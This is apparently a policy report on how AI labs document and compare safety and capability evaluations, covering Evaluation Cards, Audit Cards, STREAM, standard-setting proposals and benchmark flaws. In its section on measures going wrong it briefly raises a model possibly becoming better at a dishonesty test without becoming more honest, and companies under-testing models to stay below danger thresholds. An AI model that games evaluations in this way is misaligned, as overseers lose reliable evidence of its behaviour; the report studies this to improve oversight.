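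Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a working website that collects published results automatically. They argue that developers have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. For each result, the site indicates:

- whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available
- how much documentation the benchmark has
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the result
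- whether results from different sources are comparable

The site also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Regulators and other general readers can choose a plain-language view, while researchers can see the individual settings. The site gives no grades or pass marks.

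Ghosh and colleagues applied this system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing in 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The missing settings were usually the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Results for benchmarks that test agents never included information on the plan and limits of the evaluation. Where outsiders and developers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and developers' contained none.

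Of the model and benchmark pairs, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 had scores that differed by more than the site's 5 per cent threshold. This is a good reason to distrust single-source scores, but the site uses the same threshold for every test and ignores sampling error, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

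The finding on benchmark documentation is less reliable because it partly reflects gaps in Ghosh and colleagues' own collection. The median benchmark had information for 3 of the 28 required fields (10.7 per cent), but they had a matching benchmark description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and some of the fields were new ones that nobody had filled in yet.

### Audit Cards

The templates above describe tests, but readers also need to know who ran them and under what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every evaluation report cover six subjects: the auditors' identity, scope, methods, access and resources, process integrity, and review arrangements. Process integrity includes how the auditors were chosen, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. The paper also recommends that auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions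 and limits for all six subjects.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on six subjects and three general principles (justifications, assumptions and limits), giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account. The average across all nine was 0.86. Among the six subjects, reports scored highest on scope, at 1.25, and lowest on access, at 0.35, and integrity, at 0.15.

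The integrity average comes from three reports, all by developers, that scored one point each and mostly gave information about the people who provided human baselines. Every report by METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes scored zero. Readers therefore couldn't check whether these evaluators had conflicts of interest, but a zero isn't evidence that they did. None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would go out of date, for example after further training of the model.

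Existing rules do little to fill these gaps. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 required or recommended disclosures about integrity and only 2 about access. The newer agreements for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI do make some of this information public.

| Template | What it describes | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A chemical or biological benchmark in a model report | Checking the evidence for a safety finding | Doesn't judge the quality of the test |
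| EvalCards | A model's results across many benchmarks | Getting a quick overview | Has little room for complex tests |
| Evaluation Cards | Results and benchmarks from many sources | Finding missing settings and conflicting scores | Can miss information outside its collection |
| Audit Cards | The conditions of an evaluation | Judging how independent the testers were | Relies on testers to describe themselves accurately |

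### What a comparable measure would need

Templates make tests easier to understand, but comparing companies also requires running the tests in the same way. A shared measure would need:

- the same tasks for every model, with new ones before models can learn the old ones in training
- the same elicitation budget, including prompts, tools, staff time and computing power
- a confidence interval and a stated number of runs
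- a human score, with details of who took part
- results for stated safeguard settings, ideally with safeguards both on and off

A mean score shows how a model usually performs, but an attacker may need only one good answer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest that dangerous-capability reports will usually need both the mean and the maximum score.

The human participants need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. If they do badly because they are bored or rushed, the model will look more dangerous than it is.

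A model can score higher with its safeguards on than with them off. McCaslin and colleagues note that this happened in two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1. The training that stops a model from refusing may also damage some of its abilities, so testers should report results for both versions.

Even a perfectly comparable capability score would not measure risk, because it leaves out safeguards. In an invented example, model A succeeds at 60 per cent of dangerous tasks, but its safeguards let through only 1 in 500 attempts to misuse it. Model B succeeds at 20 per cent, but its safeguards let through half of all attempts. The chance that an attempt gets useful dangerous help is 0.60 × 0.002 = 0.0012 for A and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for B. Model B, though less capable, is about 83 times as risky per attempt. The total risk also depends on how many people try, what else they need and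 how much harm a success would cause.

Outside testing often covers only part of this calculation. SecureBio found that a group of OpenAI models had strong high-level reasoning in biology, but it did not systematically test how well their safeguards resisted jailbreaks. It therefore concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan an attack "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". A table ranking models by their biology scores would omit the uncertainty about their safeguards.

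### Who would set the standard

The main proposals differ in how much they would standardise and whom they would suit. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, has published recommendations on disclosure. Recommendations can spread good practice quickly, and companies that helped shape them may be more willing to follow them. But companies can ignore any they find inconvenient, and an organisation with corporate members has a reason not to ask for too much.

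Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could go beyond standard headings by maintaining tests, running them on every company's models and replacing them when they are no longer useful. A common rule would also protect a careful company from a rival with looser standards. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in the outcome, though, because the body would judge its models and because testing costs that a large company can afford might keep a small competitor out. The body would need its own funding and staff, and the power to publish results without a company's consent.

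The investment firm a16z favours less disclosure, in the form of a short "model facts" label similar to a nutrition label on food. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from a disclosure requirement that is cheap and predictable. A label would suit a customer who wants to know what a model is for and which languages it handles. It would be too short to include the elicitation methods, grading rules and uncertainty behind a finding on biological weapons. A label could work as the first page of a longer document, but replacing system cards with it would remove most of the evidence that outsiders can check.

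Cost is a stronger objection to new tests than to better reporting. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and provide a three-page form. A developer that has run a test already knows how many questions the test had and which version of the model it tested. A proper human baseline is much more expensive, so a small developer could reasonably compare its model with a more capable one whose risks are better known instead, as STREAM allows.

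### When the measure goes wrong

One objection to reporting standards is that people will mistake a complete report for a rigorous test. McCaslin and colleagues, who designed STREAM, warn that it can't show whether a model is safe, and Ghosh and colleagues say their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". STREAM requires specific facts, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, which is meant to discourage empty answers. But a company that openly describes a poor test can still get full credit, so a regulator shouldn't use the score as a pass mark for safety.

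A company may also change its behaviour to suit the measure. When developers compete on ability, they have a reason to train for well-known tests or publish only their best results. A danger threshold gives them a reason to seek low scores instead, because a company can avoid costly safeguards by testing its model less thoroughly. A fixed elicitation budget and outside testers would make under-testing harder. Grok 4.1 Thinking's dishonesty score was just inside xAI's limit, but outsiders can't tell from the score whether xAI made the model more honest in general or just better at the test.

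Tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of those had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The 138 problems made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, so at least 16 per cent of all its problems were faulty. A model that fixed every bug correctly might therefore score 84 per cent or less, and might never reach a safety threshold set at 90 per cent. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

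A test can become saturated soon after its errors are corrected. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version of the hardest tier, which had 43 problems, and Epoch declared that tier saturated. A threshold based on the original version would have needed two revisions in a few months.

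Safety tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI added harder tests of disallowed content because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated". McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100 per cent, which suggests that some of the answer keys were wrong. A reader might mistake such a plateau for a sign that models had stopped improving.

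These failures are a good reason not to write a single test score permanently into law. They are a weaker reason to avoid shared tests, because companies' private tests can have the same faults and outsiders are less likely to find them. OpenAI and Epoch could correct or reject these benchmarks because they had access to the problems and solutions.

A standard could plan for this by giving every test a version number and every threshold an expiry date. Testers would run several models on both the old and new versions before switching, so readers could tell a change in the models from a change in the test. OpenAI (2026) took a small step in this direction on 22 September, when it updated some of Astra's alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. If a dangerous-capability test expired before a replacement was ready, companies could keep the stronger safeguards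 until they had a test that could justify removing them.
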